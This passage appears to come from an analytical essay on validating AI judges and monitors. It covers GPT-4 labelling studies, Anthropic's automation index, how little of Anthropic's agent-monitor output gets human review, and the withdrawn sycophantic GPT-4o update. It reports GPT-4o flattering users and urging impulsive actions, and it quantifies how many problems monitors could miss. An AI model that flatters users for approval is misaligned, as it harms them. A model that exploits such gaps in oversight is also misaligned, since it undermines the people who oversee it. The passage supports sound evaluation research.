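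The experts did not re-judge examples on which the AI and the original label agreed, so they could not find mistakes the two shared. The only correction they could make was to change a label to match the AI's. On the corrected labels, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. Much of this gain may be real, but if the experts had also reviewed a sample of the undisputed labels, they could have found errors that lowered the score.

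The experts could reach the right label by reading two short texts, so this review provides little evidence about judgments that people can recognise but not produce. Showing the experts the AI's reasons would have helped with harder cases, but would also have made their agreement less independent. A developer could combine the two approaches by recording blind judgments first, then showing the AI's explanation, and sending the cases where judgments changed to experts who have seen neither the explanation nor the earlier judgments.

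### Agreement between graders and experts

Before relying on an AI judge, developers often compare its agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. Zheng and colleagues found that, on the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen rater 85% of the time, while two raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. The method of comparison favours GPT-4, so its higher agreement rate may not mean that it was a better judge than the average rater.

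A judge that sides with the majority can agree with human raters more often than they agree with one another. If three raters vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three raters. Zheng and colleagues point out this problem and also report that GPT-4 matched the majority vote 85% of the time, compared with 90% for individual raters, although each rater's own vote counted towards the majority.

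These figures leave out ties. The researchers ran GPT-4 on each pair in both orders and counted the result as a tie if its verdict changed. Those ties, and ties that GPT-4 or a rater chose outright, removed about 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and raters. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with raters 66% of the time, and raters agreed with one another 63% of the time.

Agreement also depended on how close the chatbots were in quality, rising from 70% for similar ones to almost 100% when one was far better. A judge can therefore get a high average from easy pairs, even though developers most need help with close ones.

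A judge's consistency can also be misleading. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the same label 85% of the time when the researchers varied the prompt, while crowdworkers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, barely better than chance. The crowdworkers' labels were clearly poor, but GPT-4's consistency doesn't show that its labels were right, because a model that makes the same mistake under every prompt is also consistent.

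Agreement with experts has an important advantage over endorsement because the experts judge before the AI can influence them. But like agreement with earlier human ratings, it counts improvements on the experts' judgments as failures, so the developer has to examine the disagreements to find out which side was right, as Nahum and colleagues did.

### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from the research non-profit Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, for no AI involvement, to AL5, for full autonomy. At AL3, the AI does large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from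 less than 1% in February, and more than 90% at AL3 or above.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

The line between AL3 and AL4 matters a great deal because most of the work is just below it. If 70% of the work belonged at AL3 and the models wrongly moved a tenth of that AL3 work up to AL4, the headline figure would rise by seven points. A constant tendency to overrate is less likely to explain the whole increase since February, when the same index put almost nothing at AL4. But this assumes that Anthropic rated both months the same way, and that February already had plenty of AL3 work that the models could have overrated.

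Neither Raj's report nor CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* mentions a human check of the ratings. Anthropic may have done one, but to assess the 26% figure, readers would need to know how many ratings people checked, whether they saw the model's rating first, and how often they disagreed with it. Employees could rate a random sample of their own tasks before seeing the AI's rating. They might be biased about how much they contributed, so the company could also ask colleagues to rate the same tasks from the logs.

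General impressions from staff would be less useful. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of staff about using the company's models. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

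METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, a different question from whether a model rated each task correctly. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment for much of the assessment.

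Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents does include human review. The monitors look for problems in the agents' work and are separate from the index, but the same question applies to them of how far people's approval of a few AI judgments can support the rest. Raj reports that one monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and that about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach people, or about one flagged transcript in 2,000.

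Raj doesn't say how many of the 50 the reviewers uphold. Even if they upheld all 50, that would show only that the monitor is usually right about its most serious flags. It would be weak evidence about the other 99,950 flags and no evidence about problems the monitor missed. According to Business Today, the monitor flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If reviewers checked 300 random unflagged transcripts and found no problems, about 1% of all unflagged transcripts could still have problems, or at least half a million a week.

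A company can't solve this just by asking staff to read more. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August Anthropic's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Reading all of their agents' output would take even non-technical employees half their work week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, so they increasingly depend on software to choose what they read. Reading a small random sample, chosen independently of those tools, would at least give people a chance to find problems the tools don't look for.

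### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it days later because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI does not report an experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

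Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' misgivings because users had responded well.

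The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI at first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

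User approval failed here as a release check. OpenAI knew that people liked the new version, but not how often they would approve agreeable answers that were bad for them. It could have estimated this by adding deliberately sycophantic answers to the trial, as developers do with seeded errors. OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

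The case is much weaker evidence about careful endorsement of single judgments. Users were reacting to answers addressed to them, often about their own lives, and could respond with one click. They weren't reviewing an AI judge's verdict on someone else's answer, and nobody had given them evidence to check or asked them to look for flaws. OpenAI gives no approval figures, so even a rough estimate of *f* isn't possible from this record. OpenAI does say that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which suggests users' rejections were more informative than their approvals.

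The expert testers noticed something that the numbers didn't show, which offers some support for closer human review. But OpenAI described their concerns after it knew the update had failed, and it doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they have doubts about most new versions, those doubts would be a poor reason to delay one.

Reviewers who carefully endorsed judgments one at a time might also have missed part of the problem. A reviewer could reasonably approve one warm reply to an anxious user after another without seeing that the model encouraged almost everyone in almost everything they proposed. To notice that, the reviewer would need to compare many answers, including replies to people who held opposite views or were about to make a bad decision.
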